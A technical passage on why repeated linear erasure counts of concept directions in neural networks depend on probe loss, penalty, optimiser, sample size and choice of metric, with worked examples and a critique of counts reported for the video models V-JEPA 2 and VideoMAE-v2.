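A ridge penalty depends on the length of w, which depends on the units of each coordinate. If a researcher records a coordinate in millimetres instead of metres, its values become 1,000 times larger, so the coefficient that gives the same predictions is 1,000 times smaller and contributes a million times less to the penalty.

When every coordinate changes by the same factor k, multiplying λ by k² restores the original penalty. Sadeghi and Becker found a large difference in scale between models, with an average variance τ of about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A penalty of λ = 1 is thus about 100 times the average variance in Llama, which puts the probe well towards the mean difference, but at most 1/4,000 of it in Gemma. Two researchers who both report "ridge regression with λ = 1" may therefore have used opposite ends of the path.

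For a general change of coordinates from X to XA, no single number can make up the difference. The probe w becomes A⁻¹w, and Jin and colleagues note that the original penalty then becomes

$$\lambda\, w_Z^\top A^\top A\, w_Z, \qquad w_Z = A^{-1}w$$

Unless A stretches all directions equally, this is not a multiple of the squared length of w_Z. Fitting an ordinary ridge probe in the new coordinates therefore applies a different penalty, whatever the value of λ.

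Common preprocessing steps affect the penalty differently. A rotation to principal components preserves all lengths, so it changes neither the ridge probe nor the erasure. Keeping only the top k components limits the count to k. Scaling each principal component to variance 1 whitens the data, so V becomes the identity matrix. The identity has only one distinct eigenvalue, so for a yes-or-no label the exact count falls to 1 at every λ.

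Standardising the original coordinates is more common than whitening, and it undoes changes of units in individual coordinates but not mixing between them. Jin and colleagues mixed the coordinates of V-JEPA 2's representations using matrices with a fixed ratio of greatest to least stretch, standardised every coordinate again, and removed ten directions for hand contact. A probe then reached an average AUROC of 0.60 with no mixing, 0.67 at a ratio of 2, 0.79 at a ratio of 10 and 0.85 at a ratio of 100. Standardising hardly reduced the distortion, since mixing at a ratio of 10 still left a ratio of 10.9 afterwards.

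After fitting a probe on standardised coordinates, one must also choose whether to remove its direction in those coordinates or in the original ones. Converting the probe to the original coordinates means dividing each coefficient by that coordinate's standard deviation. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that this gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a small language model, to compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) and converted a standardised probe this way. On average, the converted direction carried no more of the representation's variance than a random one. Removing such a direction can leave the next probe with almost the same data.

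### Least squares, logistic regression and maximum margin

In some cases the choice of loss makes no difference. Li and Duan proved in 1989 that different convex losses can recover the same direction, even when the assumed relation between the projection and the label is wrong. Suppose the label depends on X only through one projection Xβ, so the sufficient dimension is 1. Suppose also that X has an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, in which points of equal density form ellipses. Among inputs with the same value of Xβ, the average of any other projection Xw is then a linear function of that value:

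$$\mathbb{E}[Xw \mid X\beta] = \alpha + \kappa\,X\beta$$

for some numbers α and κ. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(Xw+b,\,Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,L(\kappa X\beta+\alpha+b,\,Y)$$

for every loss L that is convex in the prediction. Some multiple of β therefore does at least as well as w. If the best probe is unique, it points along β whether the loss is squared, logistic or another convex one.

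When X is normal, this remains true after each removal. Given the remaining representation, Xβ is still normal, with constant variance and a mean that is linear in that representation, so the label still depends on a single projection. Without a penalty, least squares and logistic regression would remove the same directions in every round and give the same exact count. Sadeghi and Becker note that the two methods also agree when each class is normal and both classes have the same covariance.

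Outside such cases the directions can differ widely. For example, suppose six inputs lie in a plane, with the "yes" inputs at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (4, 4) and the "no" inputs at the same points with their signs reversed. Each of the three directions below classifies all six inputs correctly.

| Direction | Coefficients | R squared of the next least-squares probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (3, 2) | 0 |
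| Maximum margin | (1, 0) | 0.30 |
| Least squares | (11, −6) | 0.43 |

The input (4, 4) causes most of the disagreement. It pulls its class mean towards itself, but least squares penalises predictions far above the target, so the least-squares direction turns the other way to keep the output for (4, 4) small. The maximum-margin direction, which a support vector machine finds, depends only on the inputs closest to the boundary, and (4, 4) is not one of them. If the researcher uses one method to find and remove directions until R squared falls below 0.35, she counts one direction with class means or maximum margin and two with least squares.

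The logistic regression loss has no minimum for these six points, because once a direction separates the classes, doubling its coefficients makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent keeps lengthening w on such data while its direction slowly approaches the maximum-margin one. The remaining error in direction shrinks roughly like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Data are usually separable when a probe is trained on a small dataset, because with fewer inputs than coordinates a hyperplane can almost always separate the classes, even if the labels are random.

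*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found such disagreements in Llama 3.1 8B when studying which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. It computed three directions, all of which separated the classes cleanly. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine similarity was 0.022 between the mean difference and a covariance-adjusted version of it, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic regression direction, and 0.296 between the covariance-adjusted and logistic regression directions. The average for random directions in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.012, so the mean difference is almost perpendicular to both alternatives. Erasing the mean difference in the first round would therefore remove a part of the representation nearly unrelated to what either alternative would remove.

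Trained directions can also vary with the sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics into halves and fitted a direction on each half. For English, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged across four models from 0.46 to 0.79 for mean differences and from 0.14 to 0.37 for logistic weights. The study chose the layers where mean differences agreed best, which favours them in this comparison. Even so, logistic directions that agree this little are weak evidence for any particular subspace.

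*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) fits mean-difference, logistic and hinge-loss probes on the same representations. A study counting directions could use the same design. If the three probes give different counts, the count depends partly on the loss.

### Training as a hidden penalty

A probe without an explicit penalty can still have an implicit one, because training stops after a finite time. Suppose gradient descent starts at zero and fits a least-squares probe with step size η. After t steps, the weight along eigenvector i is

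$$w_i(t) = \frac{c_i}{v_i}\left[\,1-(1-\eta v_i)^t\,\right]$$

After very few steps, the weight on direction i is about ηt times $c_i$, so the probe points along c, as it does under a large ridge penalty. With more steps, the weight approaches its least-squares value, fastest in directions where the variance is large. With a step size of η = 0.01 and t = 1,000 steps, the weight on a direction with variance 1 has practically reached its final value, while the weight on a direction with variance 0.01 has reached 9.5% of its final value. A ridge penalty of λ = 1/(ηt) = 0.1 would give 91% and 9.1%. Early stopping behaves roughly like a ridge penalty that weakens as training continues.

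Logistic regression behaves similarly on the six inputs above. Its first training step from zero weights goes along the mean difference (3, 2), and further training turns it towards (1, 0). If we erase the probe's direction after one step, a second probe fitted by least squares has an R squared of zero, compared with nearly 0.30 if we erase it after very long training.

Weight decay shrinks all the coefficients slightly at every step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to a ridge penalty, which penalises the squared length of the coefficient vector. Most researchers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides the step in each coordinate by the recent size of that coordinate's gradients. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies probes that detect sabotage and deception, points out that the equivalence does not hold for weight decay in AdamW, a variant of Adam. None of the paper's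 selected probes used weight decay, but they still had an implicit penalty. The best learning rate was always the highest one tried, and the loss was still falling at that rate. For one linear probe, the loss fell from 0.620 at the lowest rate to 0.339 at the highest.

Adam also makes training depend on the coordinate axes. On the six inputs, the first gradient is proportional to (3, 2), but Adam scales both components to the same size and steps along (1, 1). Erasing that direction leaves an R squared of 0.33. If the plane is first rotated so that the mean difference lies along an axis, Adam's first step follows the mean difference, and erasing that direction leaves an R squared of 0. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it does not change the count under ridge regression or plain gradient descent. It can change the count under Adam, unless the researcher trains until all coordinates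 lead to the same solution.

Training details vary even within a single study. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a mean-difference probe with nothing to tune, logistic probes on standardised inputs with λ = 10, and a probe with an attention step, trained with AdamW for 200 epochs with weight decay of 0.001 and no early stopping. This variation is fine for detecting a behaviour, but if one repeated each method to count directions, each would start from a different point on the path.

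### One concept, twenty seeds

Jin and colleagues ran an experiment that combines the penalty, the optimiser and the threshold. They followed the procedure of Joseph and colleagues, which counts the directions that video networks use to represent a ball's heading, but applied it to artificial data with a known answer. Each input has a random angle θ, and the label is S = (sin θ, cos θ). The representation has four coordinates, (S + aN, N), where N is a pair of independent normal variables with the same variance as the sine and cosine. For every a, two directions are enough to recover the angle, and removing two is enough to hide it.

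In each round, Jin and colleagues used Adam to train a new two-output probe on 80% of the inputs for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.0001. They counted the round if, on the other 20%, R squared was at least 0.1 and the average error of the predicted angle was at most 80 degrees (guessing gives 90). They then removed both fitted directions and started again, for up to eight rounds. They repeated this with 20 random seeds, using the same data and starting values for each a.

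An exact first removal would again leave coordinates proportional to aS + (1 + a²)N, so

$$R^2 = \frac{a^2}{a^2+(1+a^2)^2}$$

This exceeds the threshold of 0.1 when a is between 0.38 and 2.62. The table compares this value with the average number of rounds at three sample sizes.

| a | Exact R squared after the first removal | Rounds, n = 500 | Rounds, n = 1,000 | Rounds, n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
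| 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.138 | 1.95 | 1.75 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.85 | 2.95 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 1.10 | 2.35 | 5.90 |

With 4,000 inputs, the results agree with the calculation. All 20 runs stopped after one round at a = 0 and at a = 0.25, where the exact value is only 0.05. At each of the five tested values from 0.5 to 2, all 20 runs continued to at least a second round. At a = 1, the measured R squared after the first removal averaged 0.195, with an angle error of 59.5 degrees. So the difference between one round and several still appears with a practical optimiser and threshold.

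The exact number of rounds beyond the first has little meaning. At a = 1, 20 runs that differed only in random seed lasted between three and eight rounds, and two of them were still passing at the limit of eight. The average also changed with batch size, which is not reported for the original procedure. It was 5.4 rounds with batches of 64, 5.75 with 128 and 4.9 with 256. At a = 0, the count was 1 with all three batch sizes.

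With only 500 inputs, the procedure hardly distinguishes the values of a. Even at a = 0, 45% of the runs counted a second round that shouldn't exist. Jin and colleagues attribute such results to finite samples and imperfect optimisation. Short training is probably a large part of the cause. With 400 training inputs and batches of 128, 100 epochs amount to about 400 steps, and Adam moves a coefficient by at most roughly 0.001 per step. The correct coefficients for S are 1, so many of them could not reach that value from a random start. With 4,000 inputs there are about 2,500 steps, which is enough. A larger sample therefore also weakened the implicit penalty from short training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

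### A single exact direction, estimated from data

Sampling error can create extra rounds even with no mixing and no optimiser in the erasure step. Jin and colleagues drew inputs with 1,024 independent normal coordinates and labelled each input by the sign of its first coordinate, so removing that coordinate removes all information about the label. They estimated the direction as a researcher would, from the difference between the two classes' sample means, and removed it. They then trained a new logistic probe on 2,000 other inputs and tested it on 2,000 more, averaging the results over ten seeds.

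| Examples used to estimate the direction | AUROC of the new probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| Exact direction | 0.499 |

Geometry explains most of this. The true difference between the means has length 1.6 and lies along the first coordinate. Each coordinate of the estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2/√n, or 0.2 with 100 examples. Across all 1,024 coordinates, these errors combine to a length of about 6.4. The estimated direction is therefore about 76 degrees away from the true one, and removing it leaves most of the first coordinate in place. With 8,000 examples, the estimate is still 24 degrees off.

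A researcher who then fitted a second probe would find that it also predicts the label, so she would remove another direction and add one to the count. She could repeat this many times, even though the label depends on a single coordinate and the representation contains no redundancy.

Real representations behave similarly. After a LEACE edit estimated from 100 examples, a new probe predicted hand contact from V-JEPA 2 with an AUROC of 0.876. With 6,000 examples, the AUROC fell to 0.647. For video clips that end either at the moment of touch or half a second before, it fell from 0.927 to 0.626 with 4,000 examples. Nobody knows the exact edit for these data, so it is unclear how much further the scores would fall. But high scores after a one-direction edit are not evidence that the network stores contact in several directions.

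Testing the edit on the inputs used to estimate it would hide errors in the estimate. Mean projection makes the two sample means exactly equal, so a logistic probe trained on the same sample gets a coefficient of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, even if the estimate is poor.

### Stopping rules and controls

A better stopping rule starts with using separate data for each step. In their stricter tests, Jin and colleagues use one part of the data to learn the erasure, a second to train a new probe on the edited representations and choose its penalty, and a third to score that probe. They keep all frames from one video in the same part. Many published procedures, including the one in the circular experiment, instead check the same held-out set after every round, which makes the decision to stop more likely to be affected by chance.

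The researcher must also define what counts as chance. If the rule is to stop when a probe is not significantly better than chance, the count grows with the size of the test set. For the thermometers, about 20 test inputs are enough to detect the second probe's R squared of 0.193 at the usual 5% level, and about 145 are enough to detect the third's 0.027. A researcher with 50 test inputs would therefore tend to report two directions, and one with 1,000 would tend to report three. A fixed threshold on R squared avoids this, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold.

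Jin and colleagues also tried requiring the whole confidence interval of the AUROC to lie between 0.45 and 0.55 for three rounds in a row. They concluded that the rule had almost no power with 200 validation images, and they didn't use its counts as estimates.

Jiang applied a strict stopping rule to small networks with 128 coordinates per layer, removing directions until no linear probe beat chance, up to a limit of 100. For parity, a yes-or-no label, the average over four seeds ranged from 66 directions in Mamba-2 to 100 in two recurrent networks. In Mamba, the average was 72 with a standard deviation of 35, and one seed needed only 23. Many runs hit the limit with a probe still above chance, so their count of 100 doesn't show where erasure would have ended. The guarding rank of parity is at most 1 in all of these networks.

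Control tasks can help to set a threshold. Hewitt and Liang train a probe on random labels, and their method can be extended to counts by repeating the whole erasure with shuffled labels and accepting a round only if the real label scores clearly better than the shuffled one. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* uses a related rule for arithmetic in language models. It keeps a direction only when its squared singular value, which measures how strongly the direction separates the values of the concept, exceeds a chosen percentile of the squared singular values from shuffled data.

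The control must use the same number of directions as the real probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) compared probes for parts of speech with control probes, keeping the top 1, 4, 8, 12 or all 15 directions of each. The real probe's leading directions were stronger than its later ones on the paper's gradient-based measure, while the control's directions differed little in strength. Averaging over all 15 directions would therefore make the real probe look weaker than using only the top one.

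A second control is an untrained copy of the network. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, about 100 random features were enough for a nearly perfect linear probe. If erasure gives the same count for an untrained network as for a trained one, the count is weak evidence of what training produced.

Neither control accounts for the information that the first removal leaves behind. The second thermometer probe predicts the real temperature with an R squared of 0.193, calculated from exact covariances. Shuffled labels would score zero, so the probe would easily pass that test even though one direction is sufficient.

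## Whether a network's own coordinates settle the count

Even with unlimited data and perfectly trained probes, the erasure count still depends on the coordinates. Jin and colleagues build an argument on this, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about a concept, so it should not change the concept's dimension.
2. Such a change can alter the erasure count.
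3. The erasure count is therefore not a dimension of the concept.

Their theorem about (S + aN, N), where the count is 1 if a = 0 and 2 otherwise, proves the second premise. Anyone defending the count as a dimension must therefore reject the first premise and explain why the coordinates matter.

### Networks that differ only in their coordinates

One reason to accept the first premise is that the rest of the network may not notice the change. Suppose the next layer multiplies the representation x by a matrix of weights W. If we replace x with xA and W with A⁻¹W, then

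$$(xA)(A^{-1}W) = xW$$

and every later computation stays the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, the physicists' term for a choice of description that has no observable effect.

Cain inserted such maps into two small trained image classifiers and corrected the next layer's weights, which left the predictions unchanged but altered the geometry. In both networks, an input's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change shared only about 72% of their combined members. In one network, a map whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of inputs.

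Much of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, also applies matrices to its representations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) lists the attention layers and the final output layer among the parts that do this. The weights of these parts can absorb a change of coordinates in the same way, if we ignore normalisation layers.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a result in the other direction. They consider networks that choose among candidate answers y with probability proportional to

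$$\exp\big(f(x)\,g(y)\big)$$

where f(x) is the final representation of the input, written as a row of d numbers, and g(y) is a column of weights for the answer. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form. If two such networks assign the same probabilities, their representations differ only by an invertible matrix.

The proof compares two answers at a time. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)[g(y₁) − g(y₂)], because the normalising constants cancel. This ratio must be the same in both networks. Take d pairs of answers, and collect the differences of their weights as the columns of a matrix L for one network and L′ for the other. Then

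$$f(x)\,L = f'(x)\,L', \qquad f'(x) = f(x)\,L\,L'^{-1}$$

provided both matrices have inverses. This requires d independent differences and so at least d + 1 possible answers. A language model with 4,096 coordinates and 32,000 possible next tokens has enough answers, but a ten-class image classifier with 1,024 coordinates doesn't.

For the final layer of these models, this is a strong argument for the first premise. If two networks make identical predictions, every concept has the same sufficient dimension and guarding rank in both, but its erasure count can differ because the matrix that maps one network's representations to the other's need not be a rotation. Networks trained on finite data satisfy the theorem only approximately. Roeder and colleagues trained two small language models with two-dimensional representations and found that a linear map closely aligned the two sets of points.

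The result does not automatically extend to earlier layers, where researchers do most of their probing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) criticizes studies that use theorems about the final layer to justify claims about intermediate ones. V-JEPA 2, the video network from the hand-contact tests, is also outside the theorem because it learns by predicting representations instead of choosing among answers.

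The first premise also needs a reason to cover only linear maps. Storing an angle θ as one coordinate instead of as (sin θ, cos θ) loses no information either, but it changes the sufficient linear dimension from 2 to 1. If the premise covered every reversible change, it would rule out the sufficient linear dimension as well as the erasure count. The premise is limited to linear maps because the next layer reads linearly, but some readers are nonlinear. Saurez and colleagues trained a transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same representations reached about 20% in runs where the model had not arranged the numbers in circles.

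### What architecture and training fix

A defender of erasure counts can reply that researchers study a particular trained network, which does not treat all coordinates alike. Cain concedes that normalisation layers and residual pathways (connections that add each layer's output to a running total) may restrict the freedom to change coordinates in larger models.

Residual pathways alone still leave the network's coordinates free to change, because one can apply the same A to everything the layers write and A⁻¹ to everything they read. Normalisation restricts this freedom. Many language models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides each representation by its length, up to a constant. The inputs (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4) all have length 5, so normalisation scales them equally. The map from (S, N) to (S + N, N) turns them into (5, 0), (5, 5) and (7, 4), with lengths of 5, 7.07 and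 8.06, so normalisation now scales each one differently. No matrix in the next layer can undo this for all three, because matrices preserve linear combinations and the unequal scaling has changed how the third vector combines the other two.

Rotations do preserve lengths, so the next layer can still absorb them. The Euclidean metric is therefore part of what such a network computes.

Weight decay also favours some coordinates over others. Suppose one layer writes a quantity into a coordinate with weight 8 and the next reads it with weight 2. Two weights of 4 give the same product, but their squares sum to 32 instead of 68. Weight decay therefore pushes the network towards a particular scale for the coordinate. Rotating the coordinates leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so weight decay does not favour one rotation over another.

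Some parts of a network act on each axis separately. A rectified unit replaces negative values with zero, so a layer of such units cannot produce most rotated versions of its own output. Adam also treats each coordinate separately, whether it is training a network or a probe.

Together these facts suggest a weaker premise, that a concept's dimension should stay the same under changes of coordinates that make no difference to the network. With root-mean-square normalisation, those changes are rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale. None of them alters the erasure count if the probe is fitted by least squares without a penalty. Jin and colleagues' argument fails under this premise because the maps that changed the count are no longer allowed.

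A simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues also suggests that a network's own geometry contains information. Linear probes did equally well on a trained and an untrained network, but the trained network concentrated its variance in far fewer directions. Whitening would erase that difference, so a researcher who looked only at quantities unchanged by every invertible map would miss it.

But fixing the coordinates only makes the count well defined. The three thermometers have fixed units, and a least-squares fit still gives a count of three directions where one is enough. A defender of erasure counts would need a further argument that the extra directions belong to the concept. The weaker premise also doesn't justify comparing counts between networks, because two networks with the same predictions may differ by more than a rotation.

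Jin and colleagues accept counts in a network's original coordinates as descriptions of a procedure, provided the researcher states the geometry along with the probe's loss, penalty, data and stopping rule. They reject using such a count to infer the dimension of the concept.

### Carrying the metric along

The count changes in Jin and colleagues' examples because the researcher changes the coordinates but keeps the ordinary rule for lengths and right angles. They prove that the count stays the same if the rule changes with the coordinates.

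Let G be a symmetric, positive-definite matrix that gives a probe w the squared length wᵀGw. The ordinary metric is G = I. Removing one direction under G replaces x with

$$x' = x - \frac{(xw)\,w^\top G}{w^\top G w}$$

After k rounds, collect the removed directions as the columns of a matrix U, chosen to have length one and be at right angles under G. The edit so far is then T = I − UUᵀG. In new coordinates Z = XA, use the metric

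$$G_Z = A^\top G A$$

and suppose that the probe's fitting method returns A⁻¹w in the new coordinates whenever it returns w in the old ones. The proof takes four steps:

1. The probes w and A⁻¹w have the same length, since (A⁻¹w)ᵀ(AᵀGA)(A⁻¹w) = wᵀGw. The same calculation preserves right angles, so the columns of A⁻¹U can serve as the removed directions in the new coordinates.
2. Write T_Z for the edit in the new coordinates. Substituting A⁻¹U and G_Z into its formula gives AT_Z = A − UUᵀGA = TA.
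3. It follows that ZT_Z = XAT_Z = (XT)A. The two edited representations therefore differ only by A, just as the original ones did.
4. The next round starts from the same relation between the two representations, so the argument repeats for every later round.

The probes score the same in every round, so any stopping rule that depends only on their scores stops both procedures in the same round.

The assumption about the fitting method requires a ridge penalty to change with the coordinates, as in the earlier discussion of units. If several directions fit equally well and the researcher removes only one, she must choose corresponding directions in both systems. Least squares without a penalty can also violate the assumption after the first removal, because many coefficient vectors then fit equally well. Software usually picks the shortest, and which one is shortest depends on the coordinates.

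The theorem preserves the count when we change coordinates and carry the metric along, but we still have to choose the metric, as the example (S, N) shows. With the ordinary metric in (S, N), erasure leaves (0, N) and the count is 1. If we change to (S + N, N) and carry that metric along, erasure leaves (N, N), which corresponds to (0, N) in the original coordinates, and the count is still 1. If we instead start with the ordinary metric in (S + N, N), the count is 2. When we carry that metric back to (S, N), erasure leaves (0, N + S/2) and the count is still 2, even though the two coordinates hold S and N separately.

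### The covariance metric

Covariance is an obvious candidate because it follows the rule automatically:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(XA) = A^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,A$$

A researcher can compute this metric in whatever coordinates she has, without knowing how they relate to anyone else's. Erasing a concept under this metric is equivalent to whitening the data, erasing the concept in the ordinary way, and then undoing the whitening. Cain proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates for comparing representations, for a similar reason.

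For the thermometers, the covariance matrix and the first least-squares probe give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 11 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit therefore subtracts the weighted average (4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/7 from every reading. Since the temperature enters all three readings equally, this removes it completely. The count is 1 for every threshold and choice of units.

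The same thing happens for any label that is a single number. With an unpenalised least-squares probe, the first edit is the LEACE edit from earlier, which leaves no linear relation with the label. The count is always 1 for a concept that a linear probe can read at all, so it reveals no more than the guarding rank, which needs no repeated erasure. (A logistic probe generally has a different direction, so its count can be higher, though it too is independent of the coordinates.)

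Jin and colleagues stress that there is no special reason to think covariance reflects meaning. One reason is that covariance depends on the dataset as much as on the network. Suppose a researcher estimates the thermometers' covariance during a period when the noise in all three happened to have variance 1, then uses it as the metric for the original data. Her first removal no longer subtracts equally from the three readings, and a second probe finds some information about temperature. A similar mismatch could arise if someone estimated the covariance on general web text and trained the probe on a narrow set of labelled prompts.

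With 1,024 coordinates and a few thousand inputs, estimates of the smallest variances are unreliable, so researchers often average the estimated metric with a multiple of the identity matrix. This gives the current coordinates a special role, so the resulting metric no longer follows the transformation rule. Setting a minimum for the small eigenvalues generally breaks the rule too.

The table gives the R squared of the second thermometer probe under four metrics. It compares the original units with units in which each noise has variance 1.

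| Metric | Original units | Equal-noise units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.193 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance averaged equally with a multiple of the identity | 0.057 | 0 |
| Covariance from the other period | 0.024 | 0.024 |

In the third row, the identity is multiplied by the average variance of a reading, and the result again depends on the units. The result in the last row does not depend on the units, but the count there is more than 1 at a threshold of 0.01 because the metric comes from different data.

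### The causal inner product

A metric can also come from the network's weights. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose one for the last layer of a language model, where each word in the vocabulary has a vector γ of output weights. They observe that the training objective depends on representations and output weights only through the resulting probabilities, so it cannot determine an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. (Weight decay would add a dependence on the weights themselves.) They therefore choose an inner product based on meaning.

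Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word's language cannot change in both ways at once. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that puts the directions of separable concepts at right angles.

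To compute one, they assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary gives no information about one concept through its value on another. Knowing that the word is French should not help to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are d separable concepts whose directions span the whole space. These assumptions still leave d free numbers, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them. They set all d to 1, which gives the metric

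$$G = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

This also follows the transformation rule, because changing the representation to XA changes the output weights to A⁻¹γ. Jin and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to it.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, using word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb endings. Adding the male-to-female vector to the representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Later work gives some further support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from output weights without adjusting the inner product had no coherent meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examined 28 pairs of languages in three models and found the language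 concepts largely separable under the adjusted inner product.

The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated an analysis from a follow-up study of hierarchical concepts and found similar right angles for joy and sadness, for categories made of random words, and for output weights that had never been trained. If a model had at least as many coordinates as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the words meant. Real vocabularies are larger than the number of coordinates, but random directions in 2,048 dimensions still typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. To count as evidence, angles would have to be clearly closer to 90 degrees than those between random directions.

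The exceptions among related concepts may not be much evidence for the causal inner product either. If all word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the directions from "walk" to "walking" and from "walk" to "walked" would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share "walk". The right angles do little to confirm Park and colleagues' choice of metric, but this does not show that the metric is wrong, and their steering results do not depend on the right angles alone.

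The metric also has a narrow scope. The follow-up study, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that word pairs cannot define many natural concepts, such as whether something is an animal. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work, so their metric does not apply directly to most published erasure counts.

Where both are available, a causal inner product and the covariance metric can give different counts. Suppose the representation is (S, N), where S is a score for language and N a score for gender, each with variance 1. French texts are more often about men, so the scores correlate at 0.5. The least-squares probe for S is (1, 0). Because the concepts are separable, a causal inner product puts the two axes at right angles, and erasure leaves (0, N). A second probe then predicts language from gender with an R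 squared of 0.25, so the count is 2 at a threshold of 0.1. The free numbers in this metric only rescale the axes, so they don't change the count here. Under the covariance metric, erasure leaves (0, N − S/2), which has no correlation with S, so the count is 1.

Neither result depends on the coordinates. The causal metric does not change the gender score, so gender remains a clue to language and adds a direction to the count. The covariance metric removes that clue by shifting every text's gender score according to its language. To choose between the metrics, a researcher must decide whether an edit for language should be allowed to alter gender, and she cannot decide that from the representation alone.

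## Counts of physical variables in video models

Jin and colleagues wrote their critique in response to work by Joseph and colleagues, who in February 2026 used repeated erasure to count the directions that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 use for physical variables. Both networks learn from videos with parts hidden. VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the hidden pixels, while V-JEPA 2 predicts a representation of the hidden parts.

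The counts cover three variables. Two of them, a ball's heading and speed, come from 392 simulated clips, one for each combination of eight headings, seven speeds and seven starting positions. The third, plausibility, is a yes-or-no label from IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated scenes in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen.

### Two sets of thresholds

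Joseph and colleagues train each new probe with Adam on 80% of the data and score it on the rest. Their paper gives two different rules for when to stop, one in the caption of the figure that shows the counts and the other in the description of the procedure.

| Variable | Stop, according to the caption | Stop, according to the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | R squared below 0.3 | R squared below 0.1, or average error above 80 degrees |
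| Speed | R squared below 0.1 | R squared below 0.05, or error above 90% of a random baseline |
| Plausibility | Accuracy below 55% | Accuracy below 55%, or AUROC below 0.55 |

The main reported counts are about 20 directions for plausibility and 40 to 50 for heading around layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, rising to as many as 80 for heading near the output. These counts refer to the figure, so they presumably use the caption's rule, which is to count probes. A heading probe has two outputs, so 40 to 50 probes could mean 80 to 100 directions.

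Jin and colleagues used the procedure's rule in their circular experiment. The second probe there has an exact R squared of at most 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.3, exact erasure would stop after one round for every value of a. The experiment therefore bears more directly on the counts that Joseph and colleagues obtained with the lower threshold. Some of those counts appear below for V-JEPA 2 Large, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23.

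| Layer | Heading | Speed | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 114 | 17 | 1 |
| 8 | 136 | 28 | 15 |
| 10 | 66 | 29 | 12 |
| 11 | 120 | 26 | 10 |
| 19 | 128 | 26 | 7 |
| 20 | 400 | 25 | 6 |

The count for heading halves between layers 8 and 10, then nearly doubles at layer 11. Each layer adds its output to the earlier layers' outputs, so these swings probably come from the measurement more than from the network. The count is exactly 400 at every layer from 20 to the last, which suggests a limit of 200 probes with two directions each. If each clip supplies one averaged representation, 392 clips vary in at most 391 directions, so 400 directions cannot each hold separate information about them. Part of each removed vector may be left over from the probe's random starting values, as in the earlier example where the count kept rising after the edit had reached full rank.

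In the steering experiment, the probes for heading at layer 8 fell below an R squared of 0.1 after 25 rounds, or 50 directions, compared with 136 in the table. The steering probes were trained on 240 clips, and the table may include probes fitted at separate positions in the frame, so the two set-ups probably differ in more than sample size.

About 314 training clips is a small sample for a layer with 1,024 coordinates, so each fitted direction contains a lot of noise. Removing that direction therefore leaves much of the concept behind, as in the earlier synthetic test with a single informative coordinate.

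The scores for heading also rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern from one removal to the next, which those for speed don't do. Joseph and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network stores heading in sine-cosine pairs. But every round already removes both the sine and the cosine direction of its probe. A removal also can't make new information available. If P is the projection, then

$$(XP)w = X(Pw)$$

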